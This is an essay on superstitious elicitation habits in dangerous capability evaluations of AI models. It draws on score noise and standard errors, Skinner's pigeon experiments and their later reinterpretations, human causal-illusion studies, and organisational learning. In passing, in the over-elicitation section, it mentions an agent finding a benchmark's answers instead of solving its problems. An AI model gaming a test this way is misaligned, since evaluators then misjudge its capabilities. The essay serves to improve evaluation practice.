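# Superstitious elicitation practices and dangerous capability evaluations

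## Elicitation, noisy scores and what counts as a superstition

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that bears on serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network or giving useful help with a biological weapon. Developers and governments use these tests to decide what they can safely do with a model. An example protocol from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, lists some of the decisions: whether to keep the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which could be stolen), whether to use the model inside the company, whether to release it, and whether to build a stronger version. Each decision has a threshold above which the developer must add protections or hold back, so a score that is too low can lead the developer to go ahead with a dangerous model, and one that is too high can stop useful work unnecessarily.

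A model's test score depends partly on elicitation, which is everything evaluators do after training to bring out the model's best performance. Elicitation can decide whether a model passes or fails. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives a harmless example. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. In one of the games, no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level. OpenAI's staff noticed that the test software deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, and deleted the oldest moves once the record grew long. When they kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of deleting old moves, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

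OpenAI has an obvious interest in that result, but the organisation that runs the benchmark later saw the same pattern. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the newer model's best score is 62.7 percent with the standard software and 99.9 percent with software that preserves its reasoning. (The games themselves no longer stretch the best models: ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100 percent in November 2026.)

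Evaluators have seven main levers:

- The prompt: the written instructions that the model receives with the task.
- Examples: solved tasks in the prompt for the model to imitate.
- Tools: a command line, a Python interpreter or access to the internet.
- The scaffold: the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop of steps.
- The token budget: the amount of text the model may read and write during a task (a token is a word or a piece of one).
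- Repeated attempts: several tries at the same task, with some way of picking or crediting the best.
- Fine-tuning: further training of the finished model on a small set of examples.

Under METR's protocol, evaluators adjust these levers on a development set of tasks and then measure the result on a separate test set. The gains can be large. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, cites research that equates them with a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation. It also calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and says that its methods often transfer poorly from one model or task to another. Evaluators therefore have to find out what works for each new model or task, guided only by a score that varies even when they change nothing.

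### Why the same setup gives different scores

A language model produces text one token at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the draw. Even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable token, two runs often differ. Computers round their arithmetic slightly differently depending on how the hardware splits up the work and which other requests it is handling at the same time, and when two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one is picked. When the model works as an agent, taking many steps with tools, the environment adds more variation, for instance through the timing of a command. Each token affects the probabilities of the tokens after it, so a small early difference can lead to a quite different plan.

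*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much scores vary between identical runs. It tested three models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings per model, running each combination ten times on 500 software-repair tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Within each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce this spread. Runs on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. *WatchPoint* (2026) reports similar variation in web development, where 113 of 980 tasks switched between pass and fail from one run to the next at temperature zero.

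This variation also means that a model can solve more tasks when given repeated attempts. With one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview, one of the models that Bjarnason and his co-authors tested, solved an average of 34.4 percent of the tasks in a single attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9 percent at least once, but only 15.5 percent all five times. The figure to treat as the model's capability depends on whether the person using it can tolerate four failed attempts.

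Some tests are less noisy. Chen and Qian (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, reran tool-calling tasks on three models with all settings frozen, and at most 2.7 percent of the tasks ever changed their result. Rewording the prompts without changing their meaning produced a typical spread 11 to 58 times larger than rerunning them. The most likely reason these tests are less noisy is that a short structured call gives a small deviation little room to grow, while a coding agent may take dozens of steps. Tests of hacking or autonomous work are mostly long. But the effect of rewording is a problem for evaluators too, because when a score changes after someone rewrites a prompt, the new wording may have caused the change for reasons unrelated to the idea behind the rewrite.

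### The standard error of a score

The usual measure of how far chance can move a score is its standard error. If a model solves a fraction p of n independent tasks, then

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

A score can be treated as the average of n independent tosses of a weighted coin. Each toss succeeds with probability p and has variance p(1 − p), so the average has variance p(1 − p)/n. The square root of that variance is the standard error, which is in the same units as the score.

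If a model succeeds on 16 of 40 tasks, its success rate is 40 percent, with a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 40) ≈ 0.077, or 7.7 percentage points (roughly three tasks). A 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, here from about 25 to 55 percent. If the threshold of concern is 50 percent, evaluators can't tell from this test which side of it the model is on. In that case, METR's protocol requires them either to rerun the tasks until the whole interval lies below the threshold, with a correction for stopping early, or to treat the model as above it.

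Because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, halving it takes four times as many tasks, which is a real constraint when hard agent tasks are expensive to build and run. Size also affects noise in ordinary benchmarks. In *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-language models, almost 90 percent of results varied by less than a point across three runs, while a benchmark of only 100 questions had an average standard deviation of 3.1 points.

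The formula covers both the chance variation between runs and the variation from which tasks ended up in the test. If the model always solves 16 of the 40 tasks and never solves the other 24, every rerun will give exactly 40 percent, though a different set of 40 tasks might have given 33 or 47. If the model instead has a 40 percent chance on every task, reruns will have a standard deviation of the full 7.7 points. Real tests fall somewhere between. For DeepSWE-preview, which scored 34.4 percent on 500 tasks, the formula gives 2.1 points, and the ten actual runs had a standard deviation of 1.5. Rerunning the same tasks therefore measures only part of the uncertainty, because it leaves out the variation from the choice of tasks.

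For the same reason, running 40 tasks five times each is not equivalent to running 200 tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works out the statistics for such cases. *evalci* (2026), which implements those methods in software, reports that a standard error that accounts for repeated sampling of the same item can be more than three times the naive one. It also notes that evaluation results have mostly been published without error bars.

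### What makes a practice superstitious

Suppose an evaluator adds a sentence to the prompt telling the model it is a world-class security expert, and the score rises from 16 to 19 out of 40 tasks. The increase is less than one standard error, but the evaluator keeps the sentence in every later prompt. This is a superstitious practice, meaning an elicitation step that people keep because good results once followed it, though nobody has separated its effect from chance. The term recalls the psychologist B. F. Skinner's pigeons, which repeated odd movements while food arrived regardless of what they did.

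Calling a step a superstition describes the evidence for it, and the step may still have an effect. The sentence about the security expert may do nothing, in which case the three extra tasks were luck. It may hurt performance, with a lucky run hiding the damage. Or it may help for a reason nobody knows. An ablation, which means running the same test without that step, can distinguish these cases if there are enough tasks and runs.

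A useless step wastes some of the token budget and, worse, makes the evaluator falsely confident that elicitation was thorough. Harmful steps can look sensible on their own. For example, *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes a test that instructed the agent to abstain, while the scaffold's prompt encouraged it to return as much context as possible.

Some prompting steps work for no known reason. A programmer interviewed by Liang, Lin and colleagues for *Prompts Are Programs Too!* (2024) had asked a model to explain code so that a sixth grader could follow it, but the explanations were too long. When the programmer added that sixth graders don't really like reading, the explanations became shorter "for some reason". Holtzman and Tan, in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, point out that a comma that looks meaningless to a person may affect a model's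 output because of some regularity in its training text. The fact that a step looks silly is therefore no better reason to drop it than a single score increase is to keep it.

### Under-elicitation and over-elicitation

Under-elicitation means reporting a capability below what the actors of concern could obtain from the model. The standard example is CyberSecEval 2, a hacking benchmark from Meta, on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5 percent of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory bug. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) reports that a new scaffold, Project Naptime, raised the same model's score to 71 percent on a single attempt and 100 percent with several. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) gives a second example, a benchmark of hacking puzzles on which the first published result was at most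 40 percent and another team reached 92 percent after five weeks of elicitation.

Neither original score looked wrong when it came out. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* argues that there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation has reached the best a model can do, so a low score can never prove that a capability is absent. As a practical substitute, METR asks whether another team could rapidly and predictably improve the result.

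Over-elicitation has two senses, which call for different remedies. In the first, the reported capability is higher than the model would show on new tasks. This happens when evaluators tune their prompts on the same tasks they report, or when an agent finds the answers to a benchmark instead of solving its problems. Evaluators can guard against such tuning by keeping the development and test sets separate, and they can detect the agent's shortcuts by reading the records of its runs.

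A score can also be genuine but higher than the actors of concern could obtain. The AI Security Institute notes that malicious users differ in elicitation skill, subject knowledge and access to computing power. A result that took specialists a month and an elaborate scaffold may be a poor guide to what a lone amateur could do, though it may be the right estimate for a well-funded state. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers, as summarised in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), calls for elicitation that matches the abilities of potential misusers. The comparison is harder for a model that might act on its own, since it might use abilities that no human evaluator had managed to bring out.

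Holtzman and Tan would disagree that a carefully tuned prompt inflates a score. They argue that a model can't answer anything without a prompt and a method of sampling tokens, so only the combined system can be evaluated, and if a better prompt improves the results, that system has the capability. This seems right, provided the gain holds on new tasks, but it doesn't settle whose prompt should count.

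A single superstitious step can make the reported capability too high or too low. It is too high if the evaluator publishes the lucky score that made the step look good. It may be too low if the evaluator stops looking for better elicitation methods because they believe they have already found one that works.

### What researchers have and have not studied directly

No study appears to measure superstition among evaluators or prompt writers. Such a study might give evaluators a choice of prompts that don't affect the score and count how many they come to rely on. The blog post *Prompt as a magic incantation* (2024) draws an analogy between prompt writers and Skinner's pigeons but provides no data. The inference from pigeons to evaluators rests on analogy and indirect evidence.

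The closest evidence comes from interviews by Liang and her co-authors with 20 programmers who had built software around prompts. Eleven were not always confident in their understanding of how the model behaved; one called the work "a science of faith". Nine put examples in their prompts to get better results, while three avoided examples because they believed the model would copy them too closely. Six tried to fix faults by making more or less random changes. One assumed the experts knew better and followed published best practices, but doubted that the advice made much difference.

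Ordinary users show the same mixture. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 university students use Microsoft's Copilot. The students had picked up conflicting strategies through trial and error, from friends and from social media. Many believed that the same question would get the same answer later if the underlying sources had not changed, and they frequently blamed their own wording for disappointing answers. Anyone who holds both beliefs will tend to attribute a chance difference between two answers to a rewritten prompt. Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, likewise found that non-experts tried prompts opportunistically and overgeneralised from what they saw. In *Substance Beats Style*, students who wrote prompts for code got stuck on trivial edits, although it was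 the information in a prompt that predicted success.

None of these people were testing models for dangerous capabilities, and the interviews recorded what they believed without checking whether their favourite steps worked. Unlike a student with a chatbot, professional evaluators have tasks with definite scores, the means to run them again and, in some organisations, written rules. The AI Security Institute's checklist includes a proper baseline and a pilot study, and the institute's researchers report both negative and positive results. Rules like these should eliminate some useless steps, though nobody seems to have measured how many remain.

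## Skinner's pigeons and the disputed cause of their rituals

In the experiment he reported in *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), Skinner kept pigeons at 75 percent of their well-fed weight and put each one in a cage for a few minutes a day. A clock swung a food hopper into reach at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds, and held it there for five seconds. The food was a response-independent reward, meaning it arrived whatever the bird did.

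Six of the eight birds nevertheless developed a movement so distinct that two observers could agree perfectly when counting it. One turned counter-clockwise two or three times between feedings. Another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums, and one made pecking or brushing movements towards the floor without touching it. None of the birds had done these things noticeably before the regular feedings began.

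### Accidental reinforcement, step by step

Skinner attributed the movements to accidental reinforcement, in which a reward strengthens whatever action it happens to follow. A hungry pigeon is always doing something. Suppose it is turning left when the hopper appears. The food makes it turn left more often, so it is more likely to be turning left when food next arrives, which strengthens the habit further. The turn comes to dominate even though some turns bring no food and some food arrives during other movements. Most of the birds came to repeat their movement five or six times in 15 seconds. If chance determines which movement is reinforced, different birds should develop different ones, and in this experiment they mostly did.

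The process should work best when the interval between feedings is short. Pigeons behave much alike just after eating and less alike as time passes. Skinner imagined that a hundred photographs taken two seconds after the hopper withdrew would nearly all show a bird close to where the food had been, while a hundred taken after ten seconds would show birds all over the cage, doing different things. If food returns quickly, the bird is more likely to be making the same movement as last time. A long interval also gives the bird more time to repeat the movement without being fed, which weakens the habit (extinction). Intervals of 15 seconds worked very well, and intervals of a minute much less well. Once a habit had formed, Skinner could lengthen the interval, and one bird kept repeating its movement at a high rate with two minutes between feedings.

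Habits could also change form and last a long time. One bird, fed once a minute, began with a sharp movement of the head to the left. Over many hours this grew into a turn of the whole body and then a hop from the right foot to the left. Skinner put the bird on a device that recorded each hop and stopped the food. It hopped more than 10,000 times before it almost stopped. The hopping returned when the timed feeding resumed. He then extinguished the hop again and resumed the feeding, but this time the bird began walking around the cage and never went back to hopping.

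Skinner compared the pigeons' habits to the rituals of card players and to a bowler who twists an arm after releasing the ball. He thought a few accidental connections between a ritual and a good result were enough to start the behaviour and keep it going through many failures.

That was a large claim for such a short report. Fernandez and Lattal (2025) point out in *Pigeon in a Box* that the only data in the report were a single record of one bird's steps. Steele (2019), in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*, lists many missing details, including the number of sessions and the time between each movement and the food. But other laboratories quickly repeated the observations, and the explanation seemed so plausible that for two decades few researchers looked closely at what the birds were doing.

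### What second-by-second records showed

Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, used six pigeons and kept much more detailed records than Skinner had. Four birds got free food, in some sessions every 12 seconds and in others at varying intervals that averaged 8 seconds. For comparison, two of these birds and the remaining two had sessions in which they got food only by pecking a lighted key after 12 seconds had passed. An observer pressed a button for each of 16 kinds of movement, so the likelihood of each could be calculated for every second after a feeding. Two of the birds had more than 130 free-food sessions.

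Once the behaviour settled, it had two parts. Soon after eating, the birds turned in quarter circles, flapped their wings, pecked at the floor or moved along the wall. These "interim" activities varied from bird to bird. Later in the interval, each bird began a "terminal" response, which usually continued until the food came. On the 12-second schedule, this response started about six to eight seconds after the last feeding. It was nearly always pecking at the wall that held the hopper. The one exception was a bird that put its head into the hopper opening on the variable schedule, but it switched to pecking after being moved to the fixed schedule.

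The birds differed most when no food was due and behaved almost identically when food came, which is the reverse of what accidental reinforcement predicts. On that account, a reward should act most strongly on whatever the bird is doing when the reward arrives, so chance should make the birds differ most at that moment. Staddon and Simmelhag suggest that some of the rituals in the 1948 report were interim activities, which are often more striking than the terminal response, especially early in training.

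The way the pecking began is even harder to explain by chance pairing. In the first few sessions, three of the four birds spent most of their time with their heads in the hopper opening, so food most often followed this action. If chance pairing caused the rituals, this action should have become theirs, but they abruptly dropped it. According to Steele, one bird had its head in the opening for more than 90 percent of the last two seconds before food during its first seven sessions. In the eighth it switched to pecking the wall, which it had not done in the earlier sessions and so could not have been rewarded for.

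Staddon and Simmelhag concluded that rewards only select among behaviours that an animal already produces for other reasons. They asked readers to imagine someone who breeds white mice for 20 generations without selecting for colour, then credits the last generation's white coats to "accidental selection". The mice are white because their ancestors were, and on this view pigeons peck because that is what pigeons do when they expect food. After one or two feedings, an animal can't know whether its own movement brought the food, so Staddon and Simmelhag allowed that such a small sample might produce a superstition that soon fades, but they doubted that it could explain one that lasts.

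The dispute turns on the difference between contiguity, which means that a reward closely follows an action, and contingency, which can be written as

contingency = P(reward | action) − P(reward | no action)

Suppose food follows 10 percent of a rat's lever presses and never comes otherwise. The contingency, which is the difference between the probability of food with a press and without one, is 0.1. If an experimenter adds free food so that food is just as likely without a press, the presses still coincide with food as often as before, but the contingency falls to zero. Observer's *Predictable Peckers*, a letter to a psychology magazine, cites experiments of this kind as evidence that coincidences alone do not sustain a response. The review *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* (Ingvarsson and Fernandez, 2022) reaches the same conclusion.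 An ablation estimates the same kind of difference for a step in a prompt by comparing results with and without that step.

### Three explanations tested against each other

In *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior* (1985), Timberlake and Lucas ran nine experiments to compare accidental reinforcement with two other explanations. One was stimulus substitution, in which an animal responds to a signal for food as it would to the food itself. A pigeon that has learned when food arrives would then peck when the next feeding is due. Staddon and Simmelhag had favoured this explanation for most, but not all, of their birds. The other, which Timberlake and Lucas came to prefer, was that frequent food triggers the species' whole routine for finding food, which includes searching and approaching as well as pecking.

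Their first four birds behaved almost identically. They often circled away from the hopper after eating, then came back and moved along its wall, stepping from side to side, bobbing their heads and bumping the wall with their breasts. This wall behavior appeared within the first two sessions. None of the birds pecked the wall, which is a problem for stimulus substitution. In a later experiment with 50 sessions, two of four birds started to peck it, but they spent more time on the other wall movements.

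The researchers then tried to change the routine. After 12 sessions without food the birds stood almost motionless, and when the food returned they resumed the same wall movements, unlike the bird that had switched from hopping to walking. In another experiment, staying close to the hopper made food come sooner. If coincidences with food had been sustaining the behaviour, a real connection should have strengthened it considerably, but the share of time the birds spent there did not consistently rise. Reversing the rule, so that a bird lost its food by staying near the hopper, had more effect, but all four birds began by moving along the wall and one continued to do so. The others shifted to standing away from the hopper or to circling, which pigeons in these experiments also did when no such rule applied.

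Moving the hopper changed the pigeons' behaviour more than some of the reward rules had. When the hopper was in the middle of the floor, two of four birds walked around it with their heads down, as pigeons do when they search the ground for grain.

If instinct started the movement and accidental reinforcement then maintained it, Timberlake and Lucas argue, the birds should grow less alike over time, because each would have its own history of coincidences. Their impression was that the birds grew more alike, although they did not measure this precisely. They suspect that Skinner reported so much variety in 1948 because he relied on early observations and counted any movement that became more frequent, no matter when it occurred between feedings. Several of the rituals he described, including the pendulum swing and the side-to-side hop, look like parts of the common routine.

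Most of these experiments used only four birds, usually females of a single breed. *Superstition revisited* (Fernandez and Timberlake, 2020) extended the work to male pigeons, roller pigeons, ring-necked doves and bantam chickens. None of these groups showed rituals peculiar to individual birds. The doves behaved much like pigeons, while the chickens scratched and pecked at the floor almost exclusively, as their wild relatives do when foraging. The built-in account easily explains this difference. If accidental reinforcement were the cause, it would be a remarkable coincidence that the chickens took up scratching and the doves did not.

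### Habits that outlive their reward

A habit may also begin because it produces a reward and continue after it no longer does. Eldridge, Pear and colleagues (1988), in *Effects of prior response-contingent reinforcement on superstitious behavior*, studied this with three pigeons and a camera system that tracked the position of each bird's head. They first gave free food every 15 seconds, and the birds moved back and forth along the feeder wall. Then they made the food depend on the bird raising its head into an invisible sphere, three centimetres across, near the back of the cage, which none of the birds had done before. After 13 to 40 sessions, they returned to free food for 20 to 33 sessions.

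For the first session or two, the birds mostly kept visiting the sphere. They then abruptly returned to the feeder wall, and for some time they alternated between the two patterns. Eventually they combined them, so that they headed towards the sphere right after eating and were back at the feeder several seconds before the next feeding. Two birds did this consistently and the third less so. The third bird's learned pattern had almost disappeared by the 18th session but then partly recovered, although nothing about the feeding had changed.

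The learned action survived just after a feeding, when being away from the feeder did not reduce how much the bird ate. A bird far from the feeder when the food arrives gets to it late and eats less, so it is rewarded for being close by at that moment. Eldridge and colleagues suggest that the trip to the sphere was a "concurrent superstition", an action maintained by the reward for another action that follows it. The bird goes to the back of the cage, returns to the feeder and eats, and the food strengthens the whole sequence.

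Researchers disagree about how well such habits last. In one test, Timberlake and Lucas trained two birds to peck the wall and two to turn in circles, rewarded them for a few days, and then gave them food regardless of what they did. Pecking soon fell to almost nothing. Turning declined too, and Timberlake and Lucas concluded that the natural routine had displaced both. Eldridge and colleagues interpreted the same data differently, noting that turning never fell to zero and seemed to persist mainly just after feeding, when their own birds had also kept going to the sphere. They could not explain why pecking, unlike turning, had nearly stopped.

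One possible reason is that pigeons in this situation tend to circle after eating, so a trained turn fits into their natural routine, while pecking at the wall competes with what they do there just before food. But if the birds would have circled without training, the turning may not have been a leftover habit. Nobody had observed these birds under free food before training them, and two birds per group are too few to settle the question.

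Research on pecking at a lighted key is just as divided. *Is superstitious responding a matter of detectability?* (Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe, 2023) cites experiments in which three rewarded pecks were enough to keep pigeons pecking after the food no longer depended on it. Ingvarsson and Fernandez find that in many other studies pecking declined, often almost to zero, when food came regardless of pecking. They also doubt some of the positive results, because a light that regularly comes on before food can make a pigeon peck even if pecking has never been rewarded, and even if each peck cancels the food.

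Their review also includes evidence from therapy. Therapists sometimes treat problem behaviour, such as self-injury, by giving a patient attention or food on a timer. This usually reduces behaviour that earlier rewards had built up, whereas it would often entrench that behaviour if accidental reinforcement were strong. Reported cases of accidental strengthening are rare and short-lived. A habit can therefore continue after its reward stops, but free rewards alone do not reliably maintain it.

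### Which account fits a prompting habit

Each account suggests a different origin for a useless line in an evaluator's prompt. The evaluator may have added it just before a lucky score. It may be something people naturally write because they address the model as they would a person. Or it may have helped an earlier model and stayed in the template ever since.

Chance pairing has done badly as an explanation of pigeons, but it may work better for evaluators. A pigeon on free food constantly gets fed while doing other things, so its own experience contains the comparison that would expose a useless movement. An evaluator who puts the same line in every prompt never sees a score without it. Hundreds of later runs add nothing to the evidence for that line, which still rests on the first comparison, perhaps a difference of three tasks out of 40. The evaluator thus remains in the position that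 Staddon and Simmelhag thought could mislead an animal only briefly, having seen too few cases to tell luck from cause. Nor does the evaluator need to be conditioned like an animal, since a reasonable person can draw a wrong conclusion from too little data. (Even in pigeons, Gomes-Ng and colleagues found, in a repeat of work by Killeen, that bias explains superstitious choices better than an inability to tell cause from coincidence.)

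The built-in account is better at explaining which lines people try. Encouraging the model or telling it that it is an expert would make sense if it were a human colleague. If prompting habits come from how people talk to each other, evaluators who have never met should write similar lines before seeing any scores, just as the pigeons settled into the same routine within two sessions. Similar prompts would be weaker evidence than the pigeons' similar movements, because the pigeons did not learn from one another, whereas the students Seymour and colleagues watched had picked up prompting strategies from friends and social media.

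Superstition among professional evaluators probably most resembles the trick that once worked. They rarely start from nothing with a new AI model, and much of what they carry over, likely including the instruction to reason step by step, had real support at the time. Such a step becomes superstitious only when evaluators keep it for a model on which nobody has tested it. The AI Security Institute's warning that elicitation methods often transfer poorly suggests that this matters. The pigeons' trips to the back of the cage may also indicate which steps will last. An outdated sentence in a long prompt can stay for years because it uses few tokens and doesn't interfere with the work, while evaluators would soon notice a step that used half the token budget.

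Eldridge and colleagues could identify the pigeons' trips to the sphere as a leftover from training because they had watched the same birds receive free food before training them. To recognise an inherited habit in the same way, evaluators need a set of runs on the new AI model without the inherited prompt.

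## Experiments with people whose actions change nothing

Psychologists have also given people rewards that arrive regardless of what they do. Ono (1987), in *Superstitious Behavior in Humans*, placed each of 20 undergraduates in a booth with three large levers and a counter. Points arrived on a timer set to 30 or 60 seconds, at fixed intervals for some students and varying intervals for others. Each point came with a red lamp and a brief buzzer. Coloured signals also came on, with no consistent relation to the points. Ono did not ask the students to do anything in particular.

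Only three of them developed a lasting superstition. One repeatedly gave a lever a few short pulls followed by long ones. Another touched many of the things in the booth. The third responded differently to signals that predicted nothing, which Ono called sensory superstition. Ono concluded that free rewards can shape a stable habit in people, but not consistently.

Later experiments fit that conclusion. Ingvarsson and Fernandez describe work by Rey and colleagues in which three of nine college students responded more for a while when rewards came at random times, but the effect did not return when the researchers repeated the condition. Catania and Cutts gave people two buttons, only one of which ever earned anything. Most people pressed both. They stopped pressing the useless one when the experimenters added a delay that kept a reward from coming straight after a switch between buttons.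 This looks like the concurrent superstition that Eldridge and colleagues suspected in their pigeons, though Ingvarsson and Fernandez doubt that accidental reward explains even this result. They think the change in the rules may itself have altered what people did.

They also criticise the methods of this research. Experimenters often assumed that accidental reinforcement caused any increase in activity, when the rewards might simply have made people more active. Some also measured what people believed instead of what they did. Aeschleman and colleagues, for example, told some participants to keep the word "good" on a screen and others to stop the word "bad" from appearing, although neither group could influence the screen. Participants who saw "bad" only once every six minutes, or never, were the most confident that they had found a method. Ingvarsson and Fernandez object that people who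 can talk may notice a coincidence, turn it into a rule and follow it, without the reward having to strengthen any behaviour.

That is a serious objection to Skinner's mechanism. But evaluators probably act more like people following rules they made up themselves than like pigeons. An evaluator might add a sentence to stop a model from refusing a task, see no refusals, and credit the sentence, even though the model would never have refused. The participants who never saw "bad" were in the same position.

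### How a useless action comes to look effective

Psychologists use the term causal illusion for the belief that one event causes another when the two are unrelated. In the usual experiment, participants play a doctor who decides, one patient at a time, whether to give a new drug. The drug does nothing, but the participants don't know this. They see whether each patient recovers, and at the end they rate the drug from 0 (useless) to 100 (totally effective).

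Suppose a participant sees 40 patients and treats 32 of them:

| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Given the drug | 24 | 8 |
| Not given the drug | 6 | 2 |

The contingency is the same difference between two probabilities that applied to the rat's lever:

P(recovery | drug) − P(recovery | no drug) = 24/32 − 6/8 = 0.75 − 0.75 = 0

Patients do equally well without the drug, but the participant has seen 24 people take it and get better, more than half of all the cases, and only eight people go without it. If the participant had treated 20 patients instead, 15 would have taken the drug and got better, and there would have been 20 untreated patients to compare them with. The contingency would still have been zero, but that would have been much easier to see.

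*Illusions of causality* (Matute, Blanco and colleagues, 2015) reviews two decades of these experiments. People give extra weight to cases in which the action and the outcome occur together, so the illusion is stronger when the outcome is common or people act often, and strongest when both are true. The paper also reports a simulation with a standard learning model, which adjusts its estimate of a cause's effect after every wrong prediction. The estimate for the useless cause was too high at first and fell gradually, most slowly when both cause and outcome were frequent. In theory, enough experience should therefore remove the illusion, but people still show it after 100 trials.

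Torres, Barberia and Rodríguez-Ferreiro (2022), in *Causal illusion in the core of pseudoscientific beliefs*, let participants decide how often to act. In the first experiment, psychology students chose 48 times whether to press a switch, then saw whether a light bulb had come on. The bulb lit up 75 percent of the time whether they pressed or not. The 100 students analyzed pressed 60 percent of the time and rated the switch's control over the bulb at 50 out of 100 on average. In the second experiment, 181 adults tested a headache drug on 40 imaginary patients, 75 percent of whom recovered with or without it. On average, participants gave the drug to 64 percent of patients and rated its effectiveness at 52. In both experiments, people who acted more often gave higher ratings, with rank correlations of 0.41 and 0.46.

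People with stronger pseudoscientific beliefs, such as faith in homeopathy, also gave somewhat higher ratings (correlations of 0.17 and 0.21). Blanco, Barberia and Matute had earlier found a similar link for paranormal beliefs and could explain all of it by how often believers acted. In the study by Torres and colleagues, the link remained after they controlled for the number of actions, which suggests that believers also interpret the same evidence differently. However, the correlations are weak and can't show whether the illusion leads to the beliefs.

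An average rating near 50 is hard to interpret too, since some participants may have chosen the middle of the scale because they were unsure. McKenzie and Mikkelsen, whose argument Torres and colleagues discuss, defend giving extra weight to coincidences as partly rational, because seeing two rare events together is informative. This reasoning would apply when an evaluator gives a model a new tool and it solves a task it had failed a hundred times, but not when a sentence appears in every prompt and the model succeeds on tasks it often solves.

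Torres and colleagues excluded from their analysis of the light-bulb experiment 11 students who had pressed the switch every time or never. A contingency can't be calculated for these students because one row of their table is empty. A team that adds the same opening lines to every prompt also has an empty row, because it has no results from prompts without those lines.

The research on frequent outcomes also suggests that such a team is more likely to believe a useless prompt line works when the model passes most of the tests, or when the team counts any respectable score as a success. On very hard tests, which the model nearly always fails, the team has few successes to attribute to the line.

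### Habits passed from one person to the next

Ono's students had no predecessors to copy, but people who write prompts usually do. *Behavior and illusions* (Benvenuti, de Toledo and colleagues, 2018) tested whether superstition lasts longer when people learn it from each other. The 38 participants saw a coloured rectangle on a computer screen. While it was one colour, they received 10 points at irregular times, whether or not they clicked on it, and while it was another colour, they received nothing.

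Ten people worked alone for three sessions of about six and a half minutes, with instructions to find out what they had to do to earn points. Their median click rate fell from 20 in the first session to 13.5 in the third. After each session they rated their control over the situation from 0 to 10. The median rating was 5 after the first session and 0 after the second and third. But four of the ten still gave ratings between 4 and 8 at the end, and the person who gave the 8 was clicking more than four times as fast as anyone else.

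The other 28 people worked in four chains. Each chain began with a confederate of the researchers, who clicked only while the rectangle was the colour that earned points. The first participant watched the confederate for a session and then took over while the second participant watched, and so on. The colours kept their meaning throughout in two chains of six people, while the researchers changed the colours at every handover in two chains of eight.

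When the colours stayed the same, 11 of the 12 participants clicked only in the periods with points, as the confederate had done. They also rated their control higher than people working alone had after one session. When the colours changed, participants clicked in both periods. They clicked more than people working alone, but their ratings of control did not differ reliably. In both kinds of chain, people further down tended to click faster than those before them.

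The comparison has a weakness as evidence that social learning makes superstition last. Each person in a chain had only one session, of three to six minutes, while the people working alone mostly lost their belief after their first session. Nobody stayed in a chain long enough to show whether they would have lost theirs too. Benvenuti and colleagues also acknowledge that the timing differed between groups and that people in only one chain could pass on spoken instructions, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences.

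Still, a workplace with regular turnover works in much the same way. A new evaluator watches a colleague use the standard opening lines, gets reasonable scores with them and later shows them to the next recruit. If each person leaves before they have reason to doubt the lines, the team can keep a belief that any one member would eventually have dropped. The chains with changing colours suggest what might happen when such a team moves to a new AI model. Those participants could no longer copy when to click, but they kept clicking, and did so less selectively.

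### Superstitious learning in organisations

A team can also keep a habit by writing it down, without anyone watching anyone else. *Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988) describes how organisations store conclusions from past experience in routines, which include rules, procedures and technologies. Routines outlast the people who created them, and they give newcomers "the lessons, but not the history". In the same way, a prompt template keeps the sentence about the security expert but not the fact that the evidence for it was three extra tasks out of 40.

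Levitt and March call learning superstitious when people feel strongly that they have learned something but are wrong about which actions led to which results. They expect this to happen most when results depend little on what the organisation does. If nearly everything succeeds, the organisation sticks with whatever it happened to do early on. If nearly everything fails, it keeps replacing its routines in a fruitless search for one that works.

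Both can happen in elicitation. AI models have been improving quickly, so a team's scores will probably rise with each new model whatever prompts it uses, and its usual opening lines will seem to have helped. On a test that no current model can pass, the same team may discard one prompt after another, including some that would have helped a slightly stronger model.

Automation makes a bad routine harder to discover. Levitt and March observe that computers make organisations follow their routines more reliably, which removes the accidental experiments that lapses create. An evaluator who types prompts by hand will sometimes forget a line and see a score without it. Once software inserts the line, the team will get that comparison only if someone plans it.

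Advice from other organisations is a partial remedy because it adds experience the team lacks. But Levitt and March warn that organisations often overestimate how much independent experience lies behind what they share, and that some of what they learn from others is an echo of what they already knew. If five teams recommend the same opening line, they may all have copied it from one source, and their agreement would then add almost no evidence that the line works.

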